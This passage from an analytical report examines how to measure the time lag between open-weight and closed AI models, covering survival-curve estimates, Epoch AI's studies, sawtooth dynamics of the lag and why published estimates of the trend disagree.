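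This bias always makes recent waits look shorter. The most recent closed releases have had the least time for an open-weight model to match them, so only those matched quickly have complete waits. A forward-looking chart that leaves out the unfinished waits will bend downwards at its right-hand end even if the true wait has never changed.

The backward-looking view avoids the problem, because at every date in the past it also counted only the waits that had ended by then. But if open developers stopped releasing better models, no more waits would end, and a backward-looking chart would stop at its last value, which might be misleadingly small. The daily lag would keep growing, so it would show that open models had stopped catching up.

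### Counting unfinished waits with a survival curve

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They use a survival curve, which estimates the share of cases still waiting after a given time. The standard version, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies one factor for each length of time at which a wait ended:

share still waiting = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

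Here d is the number of waits that ended after exactly that many days, and n is the number that had lasted at least that long, including any that ended that day. An unfinished wait counts in n only up to its current age.

For the 13 scores in the table, the shortest finished wait took 153 days. Five unfinished waits hadn't yet run that long, which leaves eight in the count, so the curve falls from 100% to 7/8, or 87.5%. By day 231, three more unfinished waits have dropped out. One of the remaining four ends that day, which takes the curve to 65.6%. At 243 days, one of the last three ends and the curve falls to 43.8%. That is below 50%, so the estimated median wait is 243 days, or eight months. The curve also gives an estimate of 12.5% for the share of scores that take less than 200 days, compared with 20% if only the finished waits are counted.

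A pooled curve can't show whether waits are getting shorter. Detecting a trend requires separate curves for earlier and later closed releases, compared at the same age. After 168 days, open-weight models had reached none of the four scores from 147 to 150. Among the newer scores, only the four from 151 to 154 had waits of at least 153 days by 28 May. Open-weight models reached one of those four at 153 days, so the curve for newer scores stands at 75% still unmatched. This hints at faster catch-up, but the evidence is one score passed by one model, which is far weaker than the apparent fall from 254 days to 153 suggests.

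Standard software will also report confidence intervals for these curves, but they will be too narrow because it treats the 13 waits as independent. The same three open releases ended every completed wait, and Gemini 3 Pro started three of the 13. Choosing thresholds every half point would double the number of waits without adding any evidence. One remedy is to resample whole releases instead of individual thresholds. The resulting intervals will be very wide, which is appropriate with only three open releases.

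### Epoch AI's May 2026 study

The best-known estimate for early 2026 uses the daily method and allows for uncertainty in the scores. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far. It then found the most recent date when the best model in the world was not significantly better than that open-weight model, and counted the days since.

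Epoch AI used the bootstrap, a way of estimating uncertainty by resampling the data, to decide what counts as significantly better. It drew benchmark results at random from its full set, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated every model's ECI score from the new set. It repeated this many times, comparing the open-weight model with each past leader within each repetition to cancel out the error the two models share. If the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the repetitions, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up with that leader.

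The average lag was four months, and the average score gap was 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. Under a stricter rule that required the open-weight model's own score to exceed the closed model's, the average lag was six months.

Under the 5% rule, an open-weight model can count as having caught up even when it is probably still behind, and this is more likely when the scores are less certain. Suppose an open-weight model scores four points below a closed one, and the difference has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two points. The open-weight model will come out ahead in about 2% of repetitions, which is below the threshold. If the standard deviation is three points, it will come out ahead in about 9% and count as having caught up. A new model with few test results can therefore look closer to the frontier than a thoroughly tested one with the same score. Better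 testing could also increase the measured lag without any change in the models.

The rule is still a valid way to measure how recently closed models were clearly ahead, and someone who worries about underestimating open-weight models may well prefer it. But the choice of rule changed the result from four months to six. Most claims about the trend depend on smaller differences than that, so a comparison over time has to use the same rule throughout.

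The stricter rule should give roughly the same result as the 213 days calculated above, but six months is about 183 days. The average score gap matches Epoch AI's, which suggests that both calculations use the same open frontier and the same closed models for 2026. The difference in lag more likely comes from the closed models of 2025, which affect only the lag, or from the way Epoch AI dates a match. Counting from the release of the last closed model that the open-weight one had beaten gives 261 days, which widens the difference.

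Epoch AI doesn't explain how it reached six months, so the cause of the difference is uncertain, but a small change in one score could account for it. If DeepSeek-V3.2 had scored 1.7 points higher, well within its interval, its closed match in January would have been GPT-5 instead of o3. The average would then have been 193 days, which rounds to six months. The lag by point estimates was therefore six to seven months, and the four-month figure depends on the more generous rule.

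### The October 2025 study and the apparent increase

Epoch AI published an earlier estimate on 30 October 2025, covering the period since January 2023. It reported a lag of three months in the headline and 3.5 months in the detailed results, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The score gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. Epoch AI described its 2026 estimate of four months as slightly larger, but this does not necessarily mean that the lag had grown.

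The two numbers don't support that conclusion. Four months is well inside the earlier interval, and the studies averaged different things. The 2025 study averaged the lag over score levels instead of days, like a threshold study with very fine steps. It could include only levels that both frontiers had reached, so it left out cases where open models had not yet caught up. It also counted near misses as catching up. For example, it treated DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, as having caught up with GPT-4, with 126, after about 14 months.

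The best open-weight model with a score in that study was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, at 139.6 points, while GPT-5 stood at 150. Apart from near misses that the generous rule let through, the average did not cover the ten points between them. Closed models first reached that range with o1 in December 2024, so when the study came out, the longest unfinished wait for an open-weight match had lasted 317 days, about three times the published average.

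Part of that wait appeared only because Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, from July 2025, was missing from the data. Epoch AI warned at the time that the current gap probably looked too large, because it couldn't yet score strong open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2. The warning was right, although gpt-oss-120b later scored below DeepSeek-R1. Adding the Qwen model, which scores 145.8 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table, reduces the lag on 30 October 2025 from 317 days to 197.

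The lag also varied widely around the average. Epoch AI noted that the gap had sometimes closed completely. It rated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, and the tie lasted until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. The same period of almost three years also included a 14-month wait, so no single lag is typical of it. To find out whether the lag grew between the two studies, an analyst would have to apply the daily method to both periods, with the same table of scores and the same rule for catching up.

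## Why the gap jumps even when the pace of catch-up is constant

The lag grows between strong open-weight releases and falls, sometimes by months, on the day one comes out. This would happen even if open developers always stayed exactly the same distance behind, so a sudden drop isn't enough to show that they are catching up. To recognise real catch-up, an analyst first has to know how big the drop would be if that distance were constant.

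### The sawtooth

Suppose each release that advances the open-weight frontier is three months behind the closed frontier, and a new one comes out every four months. The lag starts at three months, grows by one day each day, and reaches seven months just before the next release, which brings it back to three. On a chart, the lag forms a sawtooth, climbing slowly between releases and dropping vertically at each one.

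If each release lands L behind and releases come T apart, the lag climbs from L to L + T and then drops by T. Its average is midway between L and L + T:

average lag = L + T/2

In the example, the gap averages five months. Each release shortens it by four months, so the reductions from ten releases add up to 40 months, yet the tenth release is still three months behind.

The size of the drop depends only on how long the wait was for a better open-weight model. If open developers skipped two releases and then published a model that was again three months behind, the lag would fall by 12 months instead of four.

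Engineers know this pattern from sensor networks. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) surveys research on how out of date a monitor's information is when updates reach it through a network. Between deliveries, the age of the newest update received grows by one second per second. Each delivery resets it to the time the new update spent travelling, which is rarely zero. An open release corresponds to a delivery, and L to the travel time.

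### How often releases come

If T halves to two months and L stays at three, the lag runs from three months to five, and its average falls from five months to four. People who use open-weight models benefit, because on a typical day the best one they can download is a month less out of date. But each new open release is still three months behind, so a fall in the average lag isn't enough to show catch-up.

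More frequent releases would therefore have lowered Epoch AI's daily average for early 2026 even if the lags at release had not changed. The plot by yaroslavvb shows only those lags.

Real releases don't come at regular intervals. A release that lands L behind and stays the best for a time T adds L × T + T²/2 to the total, which is the area under one tooth of the saw. Adding up the teeth and dividing by the total time gives the average:

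average lag = sum of (L × T + T²/2) ÷ sum of T

If the length of each wait has nothing to do with the lag at the release before it, the long-run average simplifies to

average lag = E[L] + E[T²] / (2E[T])

where E[ ] means the average over releases. Squaring T gives long waits extra weight. If waits alternate between one month and seven, they still average four months, but the second term rises from 2 to 25/8, or about 3.1. The average lag is then 6.1 months instead of five, because seven days out of eight fall in the long waits.

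Uneven spacing between releases had a small effect in 2026. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* lists Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 as earlier leaders among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's main index. Adding Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro gives five releases, with gaps of 83, 57, 41 and 100 days between them. The second term is then 39 days, compared with 35 if the releases had been evenly spaced. Twice as many releases in the same pattern would have cut the average lag by about 19 days, even if each release had been just as far behind the closed frontier. If the list omits any leader, 39 days is an overestimate.

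A burst of launches does little to shorten the waits. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) lists three models from one week in April. Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro tied at 54 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52. On those rounded scores, the three launches raised the open frontier only once.

The simplified formula can also fail because a model released close behind the closed frontier may be harder for other open developers to beat, and so lead for longer. Suppose one model is two months behind at release and leads for six months, and the next is four months behind and leads for two. The true average lag is 5 months, but the simplified formula gives 5.5. Yates and colleagues describe a similar problem in networks, where a long pause between updates lets the queue clear, so the next update arrives faster. The full formula avoids the problem and needs only the same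 list of lags and dates.

### Net catch-up

Subtracting the waiting time from the drop removes the sawtooth. The result is the net catch-up:

net catch-up = compression − time since the previous open frontier-setting release

This equals the previous lag at release minus the new one. In the example with a constant three-month lag, it is zero every time. If it's positive, open developers have gained on closed ones, and if it's negative, they have lost ground.

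Compression is also the amount of closed progress that the open frontier has just covered. On ECI, Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5, and Kimi K2.6 matched Gemini 3 Pro, which came out 103 days after GPT-5. Moonshot released the two Kimi models 83 days apart, so the open frontier covered 103 days of closed progress in 83 days, a net catch-up of 20 days. The lag was 173 days when Kimi K2.5 came out and grew to 256 days over the next 83 days, until Kimi K2.6 cut it to 153.

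About four-fifths of the drop therefore only made up for the time that had passed since Kimi K2.5. The remaining 20 days of net catch-up are uncertain too. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.4 points lower, it would have matched GPT-5 Pro, and the net catch-up would have been −22 days. If it had scored 1.9 points higher, it would have matched GPT-5.2, and the net catch-up would have been 43 days. Both scores are well within its 90% interval.

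This calculation skips GLM-5.1, which came out between the two Kimi models. Including it gives a net catch-up of −70 days at GLM-5.1 and 90 days at Kimi K2.6. With Epoch AI's later scores, the figures are 33 and −13 days. Both pairs add up to 20 because the total over any period depends only on the first and last lags. A missing or badly scored model in the middle can't change that total, but it can change when the catch-up seems to have happened, which matters to anyone looking for separate episodes.

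An open release can't increase the lag, so compression is never negative. The lag at release can therefore grow by at most the time between two releases. GLM-5.1 reached that limit in the earlier scores. It was released 70 days after Kimi K2.5, and its lag was 70 days longer.

### Raschka's measurements

Raschka used the Progress Index to calculate the lag at release for several major open-weight models. Subtracting each lag from the model's release date gives the day when closed models first reached the open model's score. Raschka names the matching closed model for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo. The other three dates coincide with OpenAI releases in Epoch AI's data, and those models are probably the matches.

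| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at release | Closed frontier first at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 71 days | 13 May 2024 (GPT-4o) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | 12 September 2024 (o1-preview and o1-mini) |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | 23 April 2026 (GPT-5.5) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | 1 September 2026 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
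| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | 9 June 2026 (Claude Fable 5) |

The date for Kimi K3 comes from *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), a post by a programmer who blogs about AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed 100 days later. If no better open-weight model had come out in that time, the lag would have reached 195 days. Instead, the lag after the release was 64 days, so the compression was 131 days and the net catch-up was 31 days.

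The 131-day drop may not have happened all at once. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or GLM-5.3, the best downloadable models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in late October, may have overtaken Kimi K3 on the Progress Index too, in which case part of the drop would have come with that model's release. The net catch-up between the two Kimi releases would still be 31 days.

Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service from 23 October, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Dating that model from then, but Kimi K3 from the release of its weights, would raise the net catch-up to 43 days. The compression would stay at 131 days because the matching closed models would be the same.

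Kimi K3 lagged by 95 days at its release and Kimi K3.1 Pro by 64 days at its own, a gain of 31 days. By 3 December, 29 days after its release, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days. Comparing that later figure with K3's 95 days at release would suggest that almost nothing had changed since July, because the 29 days added since K3.1 Pro's release nearly cancel the gain.

Over the longer period from Llama 3.1 405B to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag at release fell from 71 days to 64. The open frontier covered 841 days of closed progress in 834 days, a net catch-up of seven days. Starting from DeepSeek-R1 instead gives a net catch-up of 66 days in 653 days. The estimate depends heavily on which release comes first, and the list has too few releases for either figure to be a reliable rate.

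Amazon Ergo doesn't belong in these comparisons because it didn't raise the overall open frontier. It scored 323 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had already scored 337. On the day of Ergo's release, the open frontier's lag was 91 days, not 175. Treating Ergo as the next frontier-setting release would give a net catch-up of −111 days, meaning that open developers had fallen 111 days further behind. That can't be right, because the two releases were only 27 days apart, so the lag at release could have grown by at most 27 days.

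Ergo led the US open-weight models, so it would count in a study limited to the United States. The choice of test also matters. Amazon (2026) reported in its announcement that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo by 77.9% to 74.2% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, but that Ergo won by 65.4% to 58.6% on tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses and kept out of training. Ergo would have raised the open frontier on that second test, but a company's test of its own kind of work is a weak basis for a general measure.

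### What a new closed model changes

A new closed model can widen the score gap overnight. On 22 April 2026, the best closed models scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's main index and the best open-weight models scored 54. GPT-5.5 came out the next day and scored 60, which widened the gap from 3 points to 6. The lag on ECI grew only by its usual one day, to 156 days.

The score gap jumped again in November. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that model 65 points, seven more than the previous leader, Claude Opus 5.5. The gap to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 46, grew from 12 points to 19. The index has had a minor revision since October, so the increase may be slightly off.

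A big jump by a closed developer affects the lag only later, when open-weight models reach the scores it skipped. Suppose the open frontier rises by four points every four months, reaching 151 in June, 155 in October, 159 in February and 163 the following June. The closed frontier reaches 152 in March of the first year, jumps to 160 in May and reaches 164 the next January.

The lags at release are then 3, 5, 9 and 5 months. Open developers' pace never changed, but they seem to fall behind twice and then catch up by four months at once. The open models at 155 and 159 both match the closed model from May, and the open model at 163 matches the closed model from January. Net catch-up corrects for the waiting time between open releases, but an uneven closed frontier can still make it jump. Looking at the scores on both frontiers, as well as the lags, helps show which side moved.

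### What each history predicts

The four invented histories from the start of the report show how little a drop on release day reveals. If releases come six months apart, the compression at each one after the first, in months, is:

- 8, 8, 8 and 8 for continuous catch-up
- 6, 6, 11 and 6 for periodic compression
- 6, 6, 6 and 6 for a constant lag
- 1, 11, 1 and 11 for cycles

The lag drops at every release in all four histories, so Mozilla's remark that the gap "resets every release cycle" could describe a constant lag as easily as cycles. Subtracting the six-month wait between releases from each drop leaves a net catch-up of 2 months at every release in the first history; 0, 0, 5 and 0 months in the second; zero at every release in the third; and −5, 5, −5 and 5 months in the fourth.

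The table below assumes that the closed frontier gains points at a steady rate, so the average score gap rises and falls with the average lag. The last row shows a constant lag with more frequent releases, which an analyst who looked only at the average lag and the score gap could easily mistake for continuous catch-up.

| History | Lag at release | Interval between releases | Average lag | Average score gap |
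|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous catch-up | Falls by a similar amount each time | No change needed | Falls steadily | Shrinks steadily |
| Periodic compression | Stays level or rises, then drops and stays lower | No change needed | Stays level or rises, then falls to a lower level | Stays level or widens, then narrows to a lower level |
| Constant lag | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays at L + T/2 | Stays the same |
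| Cycles | Rises and falls around the same level | No change needed | Rises and falls around the same level | Widens and narrows around the same level |
| Constant lag, more frequent releases | Stays the same | Gets shorter | Falls by half the reduction in the interval | Shrinks |

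## What the published measurements show, and why they disagree

Different studies conclude that the gap is growing, shrinking, holding steady or moving in cycles. They use many of the same releases, so most of the disagreement must come from how researchers measured the gap and which dates they compared.

### Growing since January 2025

The 2026 study of 17 benchmarks makes the most detailed case for a growing gap. The researchers used the threshold method and the backward-looking view, so they dated each gap to the open model's release. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025. Each shared threshold counts as a 4.3-month gap in January 2025.

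Eight of the benchmarks have private questions and nine have public ones. In both groups, a smoothed curve through the results is lowest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and rises afterwards. By spring 2026, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

The two groups have no benchmark in common, but they include some of the same releases. DeepSeek-R1 followed o1-preview quickly and did well on both kinds of test, so it lowers both curves in the same month. This shared drop is good evidence that R1 was unusually close to the closed frontier. The researchers cautiously treat the agreement between the curves as a sign that the trend is real, but the evidence for that is weaker, because one exceptional release followed by several ordinary ones would produce the same rise.

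The early data is also the least reliable. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, come mostly from developers' own reports. Some of the private benchmarks aren't fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and ARC-AGI's questions have passed through companies' servers during testing. Both kinds of exposure favour closed models, so the gap of 8 to 10 months measured on private benchmarks may be somewhat too long.

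Few benchmarks have results for every important model, so Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the decisions about which thresholds to trust. The researchers overruled it in several cases, always to accept more data. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, had no official score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation measured 46%, but under different conditions from the official tests. An official score near that level would probably have added gaps of about five months to the private results, well below the curve.

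The same researchers run WeirdML, one of the eight private benchmarks, and had already used it alone in 2025. In *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, they tested models as far back as a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model to match it, 13 months later. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved the closed frontier well beyond GPT-4, and then o1-preview moved it much further.

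On WeirdML, no open-weight model had matched o1-preview eleven months after its release. DeepSeek-R1 fell short, its May 2025 update came closer, and the Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 models that followed only roughly equalled DeepSeek. The researchers tentatively concluded that the gap was not shrinking. Eleven months without a match is evidence against rapid catch-up, but it can't show that the gap was growing, because it is shorter than the 13 months open-weight models took to match GPT-4.

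### Shrinking since December 2024

yaroslavvb found the opposite trend in June 2026, using the lag at release on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Among the 23 releases that raised the open frontier, DeepSeek-V3 had the longest lag. It came out in December 2024 and only matched Claude 3 Opus, from 9.8 months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the shortest, at 2.2 months behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. Between those two releases, the open frontier covered 715 days of closed progress in 484 days, a net catch-up of 231 days.

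The series avoids the false jumps caused by mixing index versions, but its shortest lag depends on which version is used. On the scores that Artificial Analysis published in April, DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, and would not have counted as a frontier-setting release. It counts in yaroslavvb's series only because version 4.1 ranks it higher.

The choice of index matters for the trend as well, since Doubleword's average over 18 separate benchmarks was almost flat.

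Epoch AI's estimates also seem at first to show a shrinking gap. In November 2024, TIME reported that the group had found the best open models to be about a year behind. Epoch AI had compared hundreds of notable models released since 2018, using their benchmark results and the computing power used to train them. Its later estimates were three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

Much of the drop from twelve months to three must come from the change of method, because the October 2025 estimate covers the whole period since January 2023. If the lag had been a year until November 2024 and zero afterwards, its daily average over that period would still have been almost eight months.

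The methods can give different gaps for the same model. TIME reported that Llama 3.1 405B matched the first GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release, which is the wait for an open model to reach a given score. But on ECI it tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, putting its lag at release at only about a month.

### Cycles that get shorter

Cloutier and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that the gap moves in cycles. In their account, each era begins when a closed developer turns promising research into a strong model and jumps ahead, then other developers work out how to copy it. They measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era.

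| Era | First closed model | Open-weight match | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5, November 2022 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 19.7 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 update, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

The 19.7 months run from the launch of ChatGPT. Cloutier and colleagues describe the time as halving with each era, and the numbers fit that quite well, since 8.5 is 43% of 19.7 and 4.8 is 56% of 8.5. But three durations in random order would run from longest to shortest one time in six. The researchers also chose the eras, models and tests after the fact, which makes a neat pattern easier to find.

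Each of the three durations could easily have been different. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 on the tests for the first era, about ten points more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so an earlier open model may have already matched GPT-3.5 Turbo's score. Cloutier and colleagues mention no open release between Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 and Llama 3.1 405B, but Mistral published the larger Mixtral 8x22B in April 2024. If Mixtral 8x22B matched that score, the wait was 16.6 months.

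The choice of tests matters even more for the reasoning era. In January 2025, the original DeepSeek-R1 was 12.1 points behind on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues used. But it had already matched o1-preview on the Progress Index and on several of the 17 benchmarks. By those measures, the wait would be 4.3 months. On WeirdML, open models still hadn't matched o1-preview after 11 months.

For the agent era, Cloutier and colleagues started the clock with Claude Opus 4.5 because experts consider it the first really reliable agent model. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days later and scored higher on the team's own tests. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, doing so with the release of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. If six months is used as the catch-up time for the agent era, the final drop in catch-up time is less than a third. If 4.3 months is also used for the middle era, catch-up time falls once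 and then rises.

The last era also starts and ends by different standards. The starting model qualified through its reputation among users, but Kimi K2.6 only had to beat it on benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that reputation and benchmark results can differ. They still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

Open models may also catch up sooner because the closed model that began the era made a smaller jump, not because open developers improved faster. Llama 2, the first open contender in the early scaling era, was 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, about three times DeepSeek-R1's deficit in the next era. The scales differ between eras, so the comparison is only suggestive.

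The slow start still appears under most of these changes. Open models took well over a year to match the leading closed models of 2022 and early 2023, and usually less than a year to match those of 2024 and 2025. The evidence that the gap halved again between the reasoning and agent eras is much weaker.

### Steady at about six months

*Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) argued in February that the lag was holding steady at about six months. Lambert develops open models at the research institute Ai2 and writes the newsletter Interconnects. He noted that every four to six months, a new open-weight model prompts people to say the gap is smaller than ever. A constant lag would produce this recurring excitement, which Lambert thinks is usually overblown.

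Many experts expected the leading US companies to pull away because they have far more money, computing power and user data. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert wrote that he was surprised these advantages had not widened the closed models' lead, especially since the second half of 2025.

This is an informed judgement rather than a calculation. The February essay gives the current lag as about six months and the most likely future lag as six to nine months. A substantial trend could fit within a range that wide. Lambert also doubts the index whose chart he discusses, and suspects it makes open models look closer to closed ones than they are.

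The scores in Epoch AI's May 2026 table give him some support. By those scores, the lag at release was 162 days for the May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1, 100 for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking in July, 229 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in December, 173 for Kimi K2.5 and 153 for Kimi K2.6. The average is 163 days, or a little over five months, and the lags show no clear trend. These figures exclude GLM-5.1, whose lag depends on tiny score differences.

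### Measurements since September 2026

Mozilla's September report estimates the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Mozilla estimated that this horizon doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones, and that open models are 4.4 months behind. In 4.4 months the closed horizon grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, so closed models can handle tasks about 74% longer than open models can.

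The two doubling times imply that open models are catching up quickly. Each month, open models cover about 1.41 months of closed-model progress (5.5 ÷ 3.9), so the lag shrinks by about 0.41 months. At that rate, it would reach zero in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. Extending the same rates backwards gives a lag of about 12.6 months in January 2025, but DeepSeek-R1 was only about four months behind on several other tests at that time.

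Mozilla's rates do fit one later result. In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking was about level on METR's tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from eight months earlier, and the rates imply a lag of 8.5 months then. But Mozilla may have used that result in its fit, so it isn't an independent check. Mozilla also describes its computation as a simplified reproduction. The 4.4-month figure is a plausible estimate of the current lag, but the doubling times are a poor basis for predicting when the lag will end.

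Epoch AI reported in September that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of visual and spatial reasoning. The test uses 60 photos of people's progress in assembling three pieces of IKEA furniture, and the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. The seven-month figure is a single measurement on a new benchmark, so it can't show a trend. Epoch AI's October estimate for cyber capabilities was similar, at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December, Raschka estimated that several flagship open models were roughly two to six months behind at release.

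The table lists the main measurements by date. "None" means that the source gives a level without claiming a trend.

| Source | Scale | Period | Measure and result | Verdict on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, reported by TIME, 2024 | Benchmarks and training compute | 2018 to late 2024 | Time behind closed models: about 12 months | None |
| *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, 2025 | WeirdML | June 2023 to about August 2025 | Wait for a score: 13 months for GPT-4, over 11 for o1-preview | Not shrinking |
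| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Average over scores: 3 months | None |
| Lambert, February 2026 | Judgement, with an Artificial Analysis chart | Up to February 2026 | Informal estimate: about 6 months | Steady |
| 17-benchmark study, 2026 | Separate benchmarks | 2023 to spring 2026 | Wait for a score: 8–10 months private, 4–6 public | Growing since January 2025 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI | January to May 2026 | Daily average: 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule | Slightly larger than in 2025 |
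| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Intelligence Index 4.1 | 2023 to June 2026 | Lag at release: from 9.8 months to between 2 and 3.5 | Shrinking since December 2024 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Different tests for each era | November 2022 to August 2026 | Time to match an era's first model: 19.7, 8.5 and 4.8 months | Cycles that get shorter |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | METR time horizons | Up to September 2026 | Fitted lines: 4.4 months | Shrinking, if the fitted rates hold |
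| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index | May 2024 to December 2026 | Lag at release: about 2 to 6 months | None |

### Starting dates 25 days apart

The longest lag in yaroslavvb's series and the lowest point in the 17-benchmark study are less than a month apart. DeepSeek published V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. A trend that starts with V3 includes the large improvement that R1 brought, while one that starts with R1 already has that improvement in its baseline.

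R1 was a big step because it was the first strong open-weight reasoning model. Before it came out, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's o1 with Microsoft's Phi-4, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's tests. OpenAI's model led by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 29 points on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark.

Much of the long decline in yaroslavvb's series may have happened in those 25 days. DeepSeek-V3 was 297 days behind on the Intelligence Index, and R1 was 130 days behind on the Progress Index. The difference is 167 days, compared with a total decline of 231 days from V3 to DeepSeek V4 Pro. The comparison is rough because the two indices differ, but it suggests that the gap shrank much less after January 2025 than the headline figures imply.

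An analyst can check whether the trend depends on the starting release by calculating it from several different ones. If moving the start by one release turns a growing gap into a shrinking one, the data doesn't support either conclusion.

### The same two models on another scale

The starting date doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the scales also disagree about individual models. For example, ECI reverses the direction of change between the two DeepSeek models at the extremes of yaroslavvb's series.

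| Scale | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index 4.1 | 9.8 months behind | 2.2 months behind |
| ECI | At most 3.5 months behind | At least 8.5 months behind |

DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 on ECI, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. No closed model passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet until September 2024, so V3 was at most 105 days behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2 in Epoch AI's later table, and GPT-5 reached 150 on 7 August 2025, 260 days before V4 Pro's release. That 260-day gap is sensitive to error in V4 Pro's score. A score two points higher would cut the gap to about five months, still more than twice the Intelligence Index figure.

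DeepSeek V4 Pro wasn't the best open model on ECI, so a fairer comparison of the frontiers uses Kimi K2.6, which was 153 days behind at release. By that comparison, the lag at release on ECI grew by at least 48 days between December 2024 and April 2026, while the lag on the Intelligence Index fell by 231 days.

Noise probably explains part of the difference, because version 4.1 doesn't rank older models reliably. On the easier tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for the early scaling era, DeepSeek-V3 was only 1.4 points behind GPT-4o, which was seven and a half months old at the time. That result falls between the other two estimates.

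Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in what the models could do. Bengio and colleagues describe AI performance as "jagged", meaning a system can do well on hard tasks and fail at simpler ones. In the results Mozilla collected, mostly from developers, Kimi K3 led in building websites and scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, half a point behind the best closed model. But in professional knowledge work it was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5, which means Claude Fable 5 would win about 63% of head-to-head comparisons between them.

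Lambert (2026) says in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that open models are very far behind on a few unusual benchmarks, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but unexpectedly strong on many others. An index that gives more weight to coding will therefore show a shorter lag than one that gives more weight to unfamiliar puzzles. Both can be right, so a user should choose the one closest to the work they care about.

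### Private tests and different measures

The difference between private and public tests explains much of the disagreement about the size of the lag. Epoch AI's estimate of 4 to 6 months for early 2026 is almost the same as the 17-benchmark study's result on public benchmarks, though shorter than that study's estimate of 8 to 10 months. Epoch AI warns that the difference between private and public tests may make its own estimate too short.

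Threshold studies can also report longer gaps than studies that measure lags at release. In the 17-benchmark study, for example, one data point puts Kimi K2.5 ten months behind, although the model was closer than that. But this effect would create a trend only if open models began to pass more or fewer thresholds at a time.

Neither point explains why the 17-benchmark study finds a growing gap, since its public curve rises too. A changing mix of benchmarks might explain it. GSM8K and MMLU are old and nearly saturated, so they can contribute little after 2024, while the newer tests have no early results. If open models have always done worse on the kinds of task in the newer tests, the average gap will rise even if the gap on each kind of task stays the same. Calculating the trend separately for benchmarks that cover most of the period, such as GPQA Diamond and WeirdML, could test this.

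### What remains in dispute

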